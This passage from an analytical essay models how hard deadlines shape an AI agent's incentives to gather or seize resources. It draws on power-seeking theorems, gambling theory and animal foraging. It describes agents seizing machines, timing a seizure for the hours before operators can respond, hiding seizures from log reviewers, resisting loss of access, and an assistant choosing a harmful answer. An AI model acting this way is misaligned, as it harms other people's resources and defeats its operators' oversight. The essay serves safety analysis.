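| 10 days | 8.56 days | 377 | over 99.99% | 39% |

A one-day deadline removes the incentive to gather resources first, because the agent would run out of time before new machines made up for the time spent getting them. A two-day deadline leaves an incentive worth about half a percentage point. With ten days, the agent spends the first 86 percent of its time gathering resources, which grow about 377-fold. An operator who checked after five days would find that the agent had 32 machines and hadn't started searching. The ten-day deadline confines the gathering to the days before it without reducing the amount.

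Whether a deadline counts as short depends on how fast resources grow. The payback time is always about 1.44 doubling times, so it is ten days if resources double weekly and 43 days if they double every 30 days. An agent whose resources double weekly should search from the start under every deadline in the table. A week may therefore be far too short to build a data centre but more than long enough to use a stolen password that opens a hundred servers.

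Gathering takes time to become worthwhile only because it interrupts the search. If the machines could keep searching while their number doubled each day, gathering would help even under a one-day deadline, raising the agent's chance of success from 4.9 to 7.0 percent. A program that can hand the gathering to a spare copy of itself may be closer to this case than a person would be.

### A small risk of being stopped

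Now suppose that gathering is a seizure, and that each day of it carries a 1 percent risk that someone stops the agent for good. The agent reaches the search with probability e^(−0.01a), so its overall chance of success is

e^(−0.01a) × (1 − exp(−0.05 × e^(ga) × (T − a))).

With a ten-day deadline, the best acquisition phase falls from 8.56 days to about 4.3, and the chance of success is about 95 percent. An agent that ignored the risk and gathered for 8.56 days would succeed only 92 percent of the time. An agent that gathers for four days has 16 machines and six days left, enough for a 99.2 percent chance of finding the password. Gathering until day 8.56 could add at most 0.8 percentage points to that chance, but would add about four points of risk.

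The next table gives the best plans for a wider range of deadlines.

| Deadline (days) | Best phase without risk (days) | Best phase with risk (days) | Machines when the search starts, with risk | Chance of success with risk | Chance without gathering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.4 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.56 | 3.5 | 11 | 55% | 22% |
| 7 | 5.56 | 5.4 | 41 | 92% | 30% |
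| 10 | 8.56 | 4.3 | 20 | 95% | 39% |
| 20 | 18.56 | 2.8 | 7 | 97% | 63% |
| 40 | 38.56 | 1.6 | 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 92 | 90.56 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 99.4% | 99% |

Without risk, a later deadline always means more gathering. With a 1 percent daily risk, gathering peaks at a deadline of about a week. An agent with only one day has no time to gather. Beyond a week, gathering declines because an agent with more time needs fewer machines, and with 92 days it has almost no need to gather.

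Changing the invented numbers would move the peak but not remove the rise and fall. If one machine would eventually finish the task, a long enough deadline makes a risky seizure not worthwhile. An operator who wants to discourage seizure could therefore shorten the deadline until the extra resources can't make up for the time spent seizing them, or lengthen it until the original resources are nearly sufficient. In this example, shortening the deadline from 20 days to 7 would instead encourage seizure.

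The risk of being stopped may have to be very high to prevent gathering entirely. With a ten-day deadline, the agent still gathers for a while unless the chance of someone stopping it is above about 37 percent per day, compared with about 17 percent per day for a two-day deadline. As in the test for seizure, an agent that expects to fail anyway has less to lose by getting caught.

### Slow starts, limits and uncertain dates

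Assuming that resources double steadily from the first hour favours the agent. Suppose instead that it must first spend a full day on preparation, such as opening accounts or studying a network. The shortest deadline that justifies gathering then rises from 1.44 days to about 3.9. This increase is more than a day because the growth that follows also has to make up for the day lost. At that point the agent's behaviour changes abruptly, from searching immediately to spending about 2.4 days preparing and gathering first. Observing no gathering on three-day tasks would therefore be poor evidence about whether the agent would gather on four-day tasks.

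Limits on growth matter most when the deadline is long. If only 16 machines are available, the agent reaches the limit after four days of doubling and has no reason to continue. It gathers for four days whether the deadline is in ten days or thirty, so gathering takes 40 percent of the time in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

Resources may also grow steadily instead of doubling. If the agent can add one machine a day however many it has, it should spend the first two of five days gathering and then search with three machines for the remaining three. That raises its chance of success from 22 to 36 percent. As the deadline gets longer, the share of time spent gathering approaches 50 percent, whereas with doubling it approaches 100 percent. Much of the alarming behaviour in the ten-day example therefore comes from assuming that resources can be used to get more resources.

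The results are also milder if extra machines interfere with one another. If search speed grows only with the square root of the number of machines, so that four search twice as fast as one, the payback time doubles to 2.9 days. An agent with ten days then gathers resources for 7.1 of them and has an 82 percent chance of success.

An uncertain deadline makes the agent more cautious. If the deadline is equally likely to fall after five days or ten, the agent has a 78 percent chance of success when it gathers for about 3.7 days, only slightly longer than if it knew the deadline was in five. An agent that planned for the average of 7.5 days would do worse, because it would gather for about six days and fail whenever the deadline came after five.

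### Insect colonies and turnpikes

Biologists have studied a very similar problem in insects. A colony of bumblebees or paper wasps lasts one season and can use its food to raise workers, which bring in more food, or males and new queens, the only members that pass anything on to the next year. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) describes the classic model, published by Macevicz and Oster in 1976, in which the colony does best to produce only workers at first and then switch abruptly to producing only males and queens. Biologists call this a bang-bang strategy.

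The mathematics is almost the same as for the agent. If each worker supports new insects at rate γ, and workers and queens die at the same rate, the best time to switch is 1/γ before the end of the season. For the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, which has a season of about 50 foraging days, Mitesser and colleagues estimate that each worker provides for 0.15 offspring a day and has a 95 percent chance of surviving each day. With these rates, and ignoring deaths among the queens, the best time to switch in the model is about eight days before the end.

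Mitesser and colleagues also modeled seasons whose length varies from year to year. The best time to switch from raising workers to raising queens comes earlier as the variation grows, as it does for the agent with an uncertain deadline. A longer average season only extends worker production and does not change the final phase. The researchers tested whether uncertainty explains why many real colonies raise workers and queens at the same time. Moderate uncertainty doesn't, because an abrupt switch remains best until the variation becomes extreme. In the sweat bee, however, the two kinds of production overlap for about 11 days, more than twice as long as their model could explain.

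Limits on growth are more likely to make a gradual change optimal. Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both?*, show that this can happen if workers become sufficiently less efficient, or die sufficiently faster, as the colony grows. A thesis, *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, finds a sudden switch under constant returns and allows for simultaneous production of workers and sexuals under diminishing returns. An agent whose later machines are less useful than its earlier ones might therefore do some of the task while it gathers resources, so early progress doesn't rule out an acquisition phase.

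A colony's success is measured by how many queens and males it produces, so it never has enough workers to make further growth pointless. The agent needs only one password. With ten days and a small risk, it stops gathering at 20 machines because it is already very likely to succeed.

Economists found a related pattern in long-term growth. According to *Ergodicity and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2025), Ramsey first noticed it in 1928, and Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named it the "turnpike" in 1958. Trélat and Zuazua (2025) reproduce the original explanation in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*. A planner who wants an economy to reach a particular mix of capital should usually spend the middle years on the path of fastest growth, even if that path has a different mix. Similarly, a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to join a motorway.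 But if the start and the destination are close together, "the best route may not touch the turnpike".

The driver's detour resembles the acquisition phase, and the short journey resembles a deadline below the payback time. The turnpike results also support part of the case for instrumental convergence, since planners with different destinations spend the middle of the journey in the same way. Trélat and Zuazua prove a modern version for a standard class of control problems. In their version, the best path stays exponentially close to a fixed state, rather than to a path of growth, except near the beginning and the end. Their theorem applies only when the time available exceeds some minimum and the planner can steer the system from any state to any other, so it may not apply to an agent with only a few hours or little control over its surroundings.

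### Episodes shorter than a takeover

Discussions of AI takeover address deadlines mainly through the length of training episodes. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith suggests that training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk of scheming. He also warns that a model that wants only reward within the episode may still try to escape or take over to get it, especially if the episode is quite long.

Gathering resources first helps a model only if the episode lasts long enough for it to benefit from them. Suppose a takeover would need six months of preparation. A model that cares only about a three-month episode would gain nothing from starting one, because the episode would end before the takeover could affect its reward. With a two-year episode, it could spend six months preparing and have 18 months left to benefit. Whether it would try still depends on the risk and on how likely it is to get the reward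 without a takeover.

This argument rules out only projects that take too long. A model with a three-month episode could still gain from an extra server that takes an hour to obtain, or from access to the computer that records its score. If it could tamper with the score in an afternoon, that would be a faster and more direct way to get a high one than taking over the world. Six months is also a guess about the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet. If more capable systems could do the same in a week, a three-month episode would no longer be short enough to be safe.

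A tight schedule may also restrain a model by limiting how long it can think. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out how good behaviour now serves its later goals and looking for chances to escape. He suggests that putting models under more time pressure could make this extra reasoning a greater disadvantage. A model also needs time to find out what resources are available and work out whether gathering them is worthwhile. But it can reuse a plan it learned in an earlier episode, so time pressure may do less to prevent familiar kinds of gathering than new ones.

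### What the power-seeking theorems assume about time

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power or resources. Their theorems are often cited in general terms, but none of the best-known ones proves what an agent with a hard deadline will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest, because in their model only the final state of the world counts. Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that uses some resources but causes no lasting loss of them, such as making solar panels, which take energy to make and later replace it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example. Every step of a cheap lunch has to return at least the resources it used, so the agent is never worse off. The agent must gather resources if a cheap lunch supplies them for a plan that beats anything possible without them, but they have to arrive by the time the plan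 uses them, so panels that replace their energy in June can't help a plan that ends in May.

The model's worked example also depends on having enough time. It is a toy universe in which each region contains a row of bits, and the agent wants certain bits to be 1. At each step, the agent can burn up to one bit per region for energy and use energy to change others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under mild conditions, the agent burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. They do this by taking a plan that leaves two bits unburned and improving it with extra steps at the end. A hard deadline would rule out those extra steps. If a region had a hundred bits and the agent had ten steps, it could burn at most ten of them. The example therefore applies to an agent that can choose when to stop, and doesn't show how much an agent could take by a fixed date.

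The theorems of Turner and colleagues, which also appear in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, assume no deadline. Their agent moves among a finite number of states forever, receives a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a constant factor between 0 and 1. They measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals. As Thorstad presents the main results, one state has more options than another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of all the other's, plus some extra ones. When any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the resulting goals give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the state with fewer. Under certain conditions, moving towards more options also tends to be the best action. In many models, an agent that has been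 shut down stays in one state forever, so most shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown.

These results hold for every discount factor in that range, even for very short-sighted agents, but they concern options and shutdown, not accumulating resources. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and only when the discount factor is close to 1, that is, when the agent is very farsighted. The thesis shows how to carry some incentives over from one discount factor to another, extends the results to many decision procedures that aren't optimal, and shows that a larger proportion of settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. None of these results gives a deadline below which agents stop gathering resources.

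A success-by-deadline goal is also hard to fit into the shuffling. The states would have to record the time, and every state after the deadline would have to add nothing to the agent's score. Most shuffles would move some rewards past the deadline, producing goals that have no deadline. A result that holds for most shuffled goals may therefore not hold for the goal the operators chose.

The password model shows that a hard deadline can lead to much more gathering than discounting does, at least when gathering is safe. Suppose the agent has no deadline, but the value of the password is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 each day, and the agent can double its resources daily at no risk. If the factor is 0.9, it does best to gather for about 3.6 days, until it has about 12 machines, and then search. If the factor is below about 0.53, it should search immediately. Even an agent that hardly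 discounts stops at about 14 machines, because by then the average search would take no longer than the payback time, and more gathering would only delay the answer. The agent with a ten-day deadline gathers 377 machines, because it gets nothing for finishing early and so uses all its spare time to make success slightly more certain.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that such theorems support predictions of AI takeover. One of his three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open fall far short of disempowering humanity, and the theorems don't show that they lead to it. Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent that enters the network can never leave. Because the network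 has so many options, the same theorems imply that most agents will tend to enter it. So either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

His last objection is that facts about shuffled goals are weak evidence about an agent with a particular goal. Most ways of rearranging a kind person's values would make them cruel, but that doesn't mean the person was ever likely to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street. How likely that was depends more on how the person's values came about than on how many alternatives exist.

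These are good objections to counting arguments, but the case for an acquisition phase rests on what would best achieve one specified goal. The password agent wouldn't enter Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep were there, because it wouldn't find the password there. It would avoid a shutdown before the deadline for the same reason, since being shut down wouldn't get it the password either. Thorstad's demand to know how much power an agent would seek still applies, and the model provides an answer only under assumptions about growth, time and risk that nobody has measured for a real takeover.

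Thorstad (2024) also criticizes the theorems more broadly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that they often treat an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't, and that they assume too little about the designers. In the toy universe of bits, for example, someone has to decide how much the agent values the region where people live, and a sensible designer would choose a high number. The point about designers has less force for a success-by-deadline goal, because the designers may have chosen exactly the goal they wanted, a password by Friday, without thinking about anyone else's machines.

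The same paper describes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent as adding up utility over all time steps, but the original counts only utility at the last step. This matters for an agent that gathers resources first, because each step without results would lower its score if every step counted.

Thorstad also suggests some simple remedies, such as capping the agent's utility so that it has less to gain from taking other people's resources. A goal of succeeding by a deadline already caps utility, but the agent with ten days still builds up to 377 machines when gathering is safe.

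## Risk-taking when the agent is behind schedule

An agent's chance of success changes as it works. If a machine crashes or a search goes badly, an agent that was nearly certain on Monday to finish in time may be unlikely to by Thursday. An agent with a success-by-deadline goal is careful while it is on course but can become reckless when it falls behind.

### Three hours and four units

Suppose an agent has to produce a fixed number of units of work by a deadline. Each hour it can use a safe method, which always produces 1 unit, or a risky method, which produces 3 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The risky method averages 0.9 units an hour, so an agent maximizing its average output would never use it.

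If the agent has three hours left and needs 3 units, the safe method is certain to succeed. Using the risky method in the first hour would lower the agent's chance of success to about 66 percent, even with the best possible choices afterwards.

If the agent needs 4 units, the safe method is certain to fail. Its best plan is to work safely for an hour, which leaves 3 units to produce in two hours, and then use the risky method until it works. This plan succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The table shows the best plan for other targets.

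| Units needed in three hours | Chance with the safe method only | Chance with the best plan | Best method for the first hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | safe |
| 4 | 0% | 51% | either |
| 5 | 0% | 36% | risky |
| 6 | 0% | 22% | risky |
| 7 | 0% | 9% | either |
| 9 | 0% | 3% | risky |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | makes no difference |

This agent takes risks when it is behind schedule because of its target, not because it values risk itself. Missing the target by one unit is as bad as missing it by five, so variation in the outcome can only help. When the agent is on course, variation can only hurt, because units beyond the target are worth nothing to it.

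The same thing happens in larger jobs. If a plan's total output roughly follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much it varies), the chance of reaching a target N is about

Φ((m − N) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a steady plan averages 95 units with a standard deviation of 2, and an erratic plan averages 93 with a standard deviation of 10. For a target of 90, the steady plan succeeds 99 percent of the time and the erratic plan 62 percent. For a target of 100, the steady plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time and the erratic plan 24 percent.

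If the risky method deleted a colleague's files every time it failed, none of the numbers in the table would change.

### Bold play and time limits

Mathematicians have studied this problem as a question about gambling. The classic result comes from Dubins and Savage's 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2005) describes its setting. A gambler wants to reach a fixed sum, can stake any amount she has, and wins or loses her stake on each bet. If her chance of winning each bet is below one half, her best strategy is bold play, which means always staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. A gambler with $100 who wants $200 and wins 40 percent of her bets has a 40 percent chance of reaching her goal if she stakes it all at once. If she bets a dollar at a time, she has practically no chance,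 because her expected losses add up over many bets.

The theorem has no deadline, so bold play is optimal only because the odds are bad. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (Yao, 2007) extends the theorem to a limited number of bets. Bold play remains optimal if the gambler wins each bet with probability at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. Yao also proves that this condition is necessary when playing time is limited, so bold play is not always best when a win pays more than the stake.

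With good odds, a deadline makes a large difference. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and wins 60 percent of her bets. Without a deadline, she should bet a dollar at a time, which makes success almost certain but takes 500 rounds on average. With a deadline, they calculate her best stake by working backwards. If f(i, T) is her best chance with i dollars and T rounds left, and p is her chance of winning a bet, then

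f(i, T) = the largest value of p × f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p) × f(i − x, T − 1),

over every stake x that she can afford and that wouldn't take her past the goal. With one round left, she has to stake all $100 and has a 60 percent chance. With three rounds left, this rule tells her to start with $50, and her chance is about 65 percent. The deadline has turned a patient gambler with good odds into one who risks half her money on the first bet.

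*Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* (Sudderth and Weerasinghe, 1989) helps explain why the best strategy differs between good and bad odds. Its player moves continuously towards a goal and controls both the average speed μ and the variability σ. The player has the best chance of arriving in time by maximising σ and μ/σ² together, if that is possible and the maxima vary smoothly enough. In a losing game, larger stakes increase both quantities (μ/σ² is negative and moves closer to zero), so bold play is best. In a winning game, larger stakes increase σ but reduce μ/σ², so the best stake depends on how much time is left.

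Kulldorff (1993), in *Optimal Control of Favorable Games with a Time Limit*, studied winning games of this kind, and Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that gives an investor the best chance of reaching a given wealth by a fixed date. In the simplest version, there is one game with constant odds, money earns no interest, and the player can adjust the stake continuously. The best possible chance of turning x dollars into b dollars in the remaining time T is then

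Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b) + θ√T),

where θ is the average gain on a one-dollar stake divided by its standard deviation. The player achieves this by copying the payoff of a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price is above a certain level on a certain date and nothing otherwise. This is the financial version of a success-by-deadline goal.

The next table applies this solution to a goal of $200, with θ equal to 0.2 and a standard deviation of one dollar per round for each dollar staked. Each cell gives the share of her money the player should stake, followed by her chance of success.

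| Money in hand | 100 rounds left | 25 rounds left | 4 rounds left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 18%, succeeds 76% | 35%, succeeds 39% | 88%, succeeds 19% |
| $100 | 8%, succeeds 98% | 16%, succeeds 84% | 40%, succeeds 66% |
| $180 | 2%, succeeds over 99.9% | 4%, succeeds 99% | 10%, succeeds 95% |

The player bets a larger share of their money as they fall further behind and as time runs out. A player with $20 and four rounds left risks nearly everything, while one with $180 and 100 rounds left risks almost nothing, even though both have the same goal and odds.

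However, a gambler who is behind shouldn't always make the largest bet she can. Schweinsberg discusses a game that loses money on average and limits each stake. Suppose the limit is $30 and a gambler with $49 wants $100. If she stakes $30 and loses, three wins in a row would take her only to $98, but if she stakes $29 and loses, three wins would take her to exactly $100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better because she needs fewer wins to recover from a loss. An agent that is behind might likewise prefer a gamble that lets it try again if it fails.

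### Birds before nightfall

Small birds face a natural deadline, because a bird that hasn't stored enough energy by dusk may not survive the night. Suppose a bird has time for one more visit to a feeder. One feeder always gives 3 seeds, and the other gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. A bird that needs 3 seeds should choose the steady feeder, and a bird that needs 4 should choose the variable one.

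According to what biologists call the energy-budget rule, if two sources give the same amount of food on average, an animal should choose the steadier one when it expects to have enough energy to survive and the more variable one when it doesn't.

The idea came from an experiment on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, published by Caraco and colleagues in 1980. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* credits it with the first experimental evidence of this kind in birds. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the juncos chose between a feeder with a constant, medium number of seeds and one whose number varied around the same average. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much the birds valued each number of seeds. Birds with plenty of energy avoided the variable feeder, and birds short of energy preferred it. Stephens stated this rule formally in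 1981.

Later evidence is much weaker. Bateson (1997) called the rule its field's most tested prediction but found that evidence for the wider theory remained scarce. Two decades later, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* still described the support for the rule as weak. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) reports a result that only partly fits the rule. When rats could travel quickly between feeding patches, they spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in standard ones. When travel took longer, which made the environment poorer, they spent equal time in both, so they lost their aversion to risk but did not come to prefer it.

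Animals also respond to differences that the rule ignores. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* notes that animals usually avoid variation in the amount of food but almost always prefer variation in how long they have to wait for it.

*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (Lim et al., 2015) argues that biologists have applied the rule too broadly. It should hold when an animal's expected reserves are close to what it needs to survive the night. An animal with far more than it needs will survive whichever feeder it chooses, and one with far too little will probably die either way, so neither has much reason to care about variation. The agent that needs 10 units in three hours is like the animal with far too little.

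The mathematics describes the best plan for someone who knows the odds, so the mixed evidence doesn't affect it. Animals have to learn the odds from experience and may rely on habits that work well in most situations. A trained AI agent may also rely on such habits, so the mathematics is a better guide to an agent that plans carefully than to one that repeats what worked in training.

### Agents that stop when the money runs out

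Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a related problem for AI agents. In their "survival bandit" model, an agent has a budget and a fixed number of rounds. It chooses an action in each round, and the reward, which may be negative, is added to the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. The agent faces a hard deadline at the last round, though its goal is to earn the largest possible total rather than to succeed at a task by then.

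In the model, an agent that runs out of money loses all its future rewards, which encourages caution. But the agent also can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of 10 it pays only 10 of a loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, and it makes risks more attractive to the agent.

The agent's choice depends on its budget and the time left. The paper proves that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best average reward, and that this threshold falls as the end approaches. An agent with a small budget tends to put survival first when many rounds remain, provided low budgets are easy to escape and some action is clearly safer. Near the end, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the best possible gains and ignores the size of the losses.

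One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's satisfaction. It has three options:

- Asking for more detail always earns 1.
- A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extreme answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10 from either loss. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the extreme answer 9, so the assistant gives the extreme one. The user would be better off with the moderate answer, since the user bears the whole loss of 100.

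Five language models also faced a simpler problem. A player starts with $1 and each round chooses between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends early if the player runs out of money. With three rounds, the best plan starts with gold and averages $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, the player should start with silver, because choosing it every time guarantees $11, whereas choosing gold first and silver afterwards averages $10.

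All five models, which are now old, chose silver for the ten-round game. For the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when allowed to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they didn't intend this as statistically significant evidence. The prompts also told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test shows that some models could work out when a gamble was worth taking, but it doesn't show whether they would look for one unprompted.

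### When a late seizure is worth the risk

An agent that falls behind schedule may gamble on seizing resources. In the test for seizure, a setback lowers p0, the chance of success without seizing anything, so the agent will accept worse odds on a seizure. But the agent also has less time to use what it seizes, which lowers p1, its chance of success if the seizure works.

Both effects appear in the hourly example. Suppose the agent could spend an hour breaking into a faster machine, after which the safe method would produce 3 units an hour. The break-in has a 60 percent chance of working, and the task ends if it fails. With three hours left and 3 units to produce, the agent doesn't attempt the break-in, because it is certain to finish without it. Then a disk fault destroys a finished unit, so the agent needs 4. Its chance of success without the break-in drops to 51 percent, which makes the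 break-in its best option. If it instead spends the next hour on the risky method and produces nothing, it still needs 4 units and has two hours left. The break-in can no longer help, because it would leave only one hour, enough for 3 units.

The password search shows the same effect more gradually. Suppose a successful seizure would give the agent forty machines, and a failed attempt would lose the task. The table shows how likely the seizure must be to succeed for it to be a better choice than continuing with one machine. The last column assumes that the agent needs half a day to take over the machines and can't search during that time.

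| Time left | Chance without seizure | Required chance if the machines arrive instantly | Required chance if they take half a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 days | 9.5% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 1 day | 4.9% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 15 hours | 3.1% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 13 hours | 2.7% | 4.0% | 33% |
| 12 hours | 2.5% | 3.9% | never worthwhile |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 2.6% | never worthwhile |

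If the machines arrive instantly, the agent accepts worse and worse odds until the deadline. If they take half a day to arrive, it accepts the worst odds about 26 hours before the deadline, and seizing them stops being worthwhile in the last 12 hours or so. In that case, the agent accepts worse odds at first because its chance of honest success is falling, then requires better odds because the delay leaves less and less time to use the machines.

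The table compares seizing now with never seizing, but an agent can also wait. Suppose the seizure takes half a day and has a 15 percent chance of working. With five days left, seizing immediately gives a 15 percent chance of success and never seizing gives 22 percent. The best plan is to search honestly until about a day and a half remains and then attempt the seizure, which gives a 27 percent chance. Waiting helps because the agent might find the password first and never need to take the risk. Even if the seizure had a 90 percent chance of working, the agent would do slightly better to search honestly for the first day and a half before attempting it.

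In the doubling model, the agent acquires resources early. An agent that can instead seize everything in one risky step at any time gains by acting late, unless the opportunity may disappear. An operator could watch such an agent work honestly for most of the week and learn very little about what it would do near the deadline.

### Penalties after the deadline

Operators can threaten to punish an agent for seizing resources, perhaps by revoking its access or deleting it. For an agent with a success-by-deadline goal, such a threat works only if carrying it out would lower the agent's score. The password agent would lose several days of searching if operators took its machine on Tuesday, but its score wouldn't change if they took it on Saturday.

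A similar problem arises in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If the players will meet again, each may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate. But if they know which round is last, both defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't earn them any cooperation in the last one, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, provided that both players reason this way and each knows that the other does.

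The agent's last day resembles the last round of a repeated game, but its incentive to behave doesn't disappear for the rest of the week, as the players' incentive to cooperate does in earlier rounds. The players cooperate only to secure each other's future cooperation. The agent also needs its machine to do the task, so the threat of losing it on Wednesday still matters even if that threat will be empty by Friday night. How long the unprotected period lasts depends on how quickly operators respond. If they take six hours to notice and stop a seizure, they can't stop an agent that seizes machines instantly at the start of the last six hours before its deadline. In that time, forty machines would raise its chance of finding the password from about 1 percent to 39 percent.

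Making the penalty larger doesn't solve this. Jarne Ornia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their assistant, which can't lose more than its remaining budget. If the loss from an extreme answer rose from 100 to 1,000, that answer would still be worth 9 to the assistant. The operator would instead have to raise the reward for the harmless option, asking for more detail, above 9. They prove that this method can always work if the agent has another action that shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one, but they don't prove that it can work in general.

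A penalty that comes after the deadline can still deter the agent if it changes the score. For example, operators might inspect the logs on Saturday and give the agent a 0 if they find that it seized resources, even if it found the password on Friday. The deadline is still hard because the agent can't do anything after Friday to change that result, but the agent now has a reason on Friday not to seize anything. It also has a reason to hide any seizure from the people who read the logs.

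A real agent may also care about more than its task. If it values access to its machine next week, or has scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, it still has something to lose on Friday night. How much this restrains it depends on how strongly it cares. Suppose an agent values success on the task at 1 and keeping its access at 0.2, and any seizure is certain to end that access. It would refuse a seizure that raised its chance of success by 5 percentage points. But with one day left, instantly seizing forty machines would raise the password agent's chance from 5 percent to 86 percent, and it would accept the loss of 0.2 if the seizure was likely enough to work. Valuing next week's access would also give the agent a reason to resist losing it, as would any goal that extends past Friday.

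## What ends at the deadline and what does not

A deadline is appealing largely because the agent should have nothing left to do afterward. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, adds that an agent with short-term goals has less reason to accept temporary losses, such as behaving well for months so that people will deploy it. Carlsmith thinks such goals could well help, but warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

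Whether the agent's reasons to act end at the deadline depends on what its score measures and whether the agent can move the deadline.

### A quart of milk

Gallow imagines that Sia, his superintelligent agent, has only one goal, to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. She doesn't need to hoard resources or improve her own mind, and doing so would be irrational because it would keep you waiting. He offers this as an easy case of a goal that doesn't lead to hoarding, not as a refutation of instrumental convergence. The example works because the errand is short. But the password agent in a hurry gathered a second machine because that shortened the average wait, and Sia might likewise take a stranger's car if driving was quicker than walking.

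One reply to Gallow is that Sia could hoard resources after delivering the milk, by turning the planet into computers to check that she had delivered it. On this view, "as soon as possible" is a surprisingly risky instruction, and "in the next ten minutes" is much safer, because once the ten minutes are over, Sia can no longer affect whether the milk arrived in time.

The reply is right about what happens after the deadline. Sia values a check only if she could correct a mistake and the correction would still count. If her goal is to have the carton as soon as possible, getting it sooner is better however late it already is, so even a check next week might be worthwhile. With a ten-minute deadline, a carton that arrives in the eleventh minute is worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing by finding out then that she needs to fetch it.

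But she still has ten minutes to check and to arrange spare deliveries. Suppose a trip takes four minutes and succeeds nine times in ten, and Sia knows at the end of each trip whether it worked. If she had all day, she could make up to three trips and have a 99.9 percent chance of success. In ten minutes she has time for only two, which give her 99 percent. To do better, she needs a helper who sets out when she does, so that together they can make four trips and reach 99.99 percent. The deadline gives her a reason to want a helper, because she can't make up for failures by trying again later. She also has to check earlier, because if she learns in the seventh minute that the milk never arrived, she no longer has time to go back.

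The reason to check also doesn't disappear completely when the ten minutes are up. Sia can never be certain that her time has run out, since her clock may be fast, just as the broomstick could never be certain that its cauldron was full. Suppose that in the eleventh minute she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she still has time for another trip, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the milk went astray. Another trip would raise her chance of success by at most one in a hundred million. If she cared about anything else at all, she would probably pursue that instead. But an agent with no other goal has no better use for its time, so it might carry on for a while.

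### Goals that repeat every year

The same reply makes the bolder claim that an agent with a repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, should not commandeer the whole planet. Doing so to look for counting errors could make the agent slightly more certain of this year's total, but it might also provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen geological disaster, either of which could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, each of these is more likely than a remaining error.

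This is a good argument against endless recounts, because a recount can correct only one year's total while a disaster could cost the agent many years of production. It is much weaker against seizing resources that would help every year. Let p be the agent's chance of meeting its target in any one year, p′ the chance if it seizes control of its suppliers, r the risk that the attempt ends production for good, and N the number of years that count. The expected number of successful years is then

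without the seizure: N × p

with the seizure: (1 − r) × N × p′.

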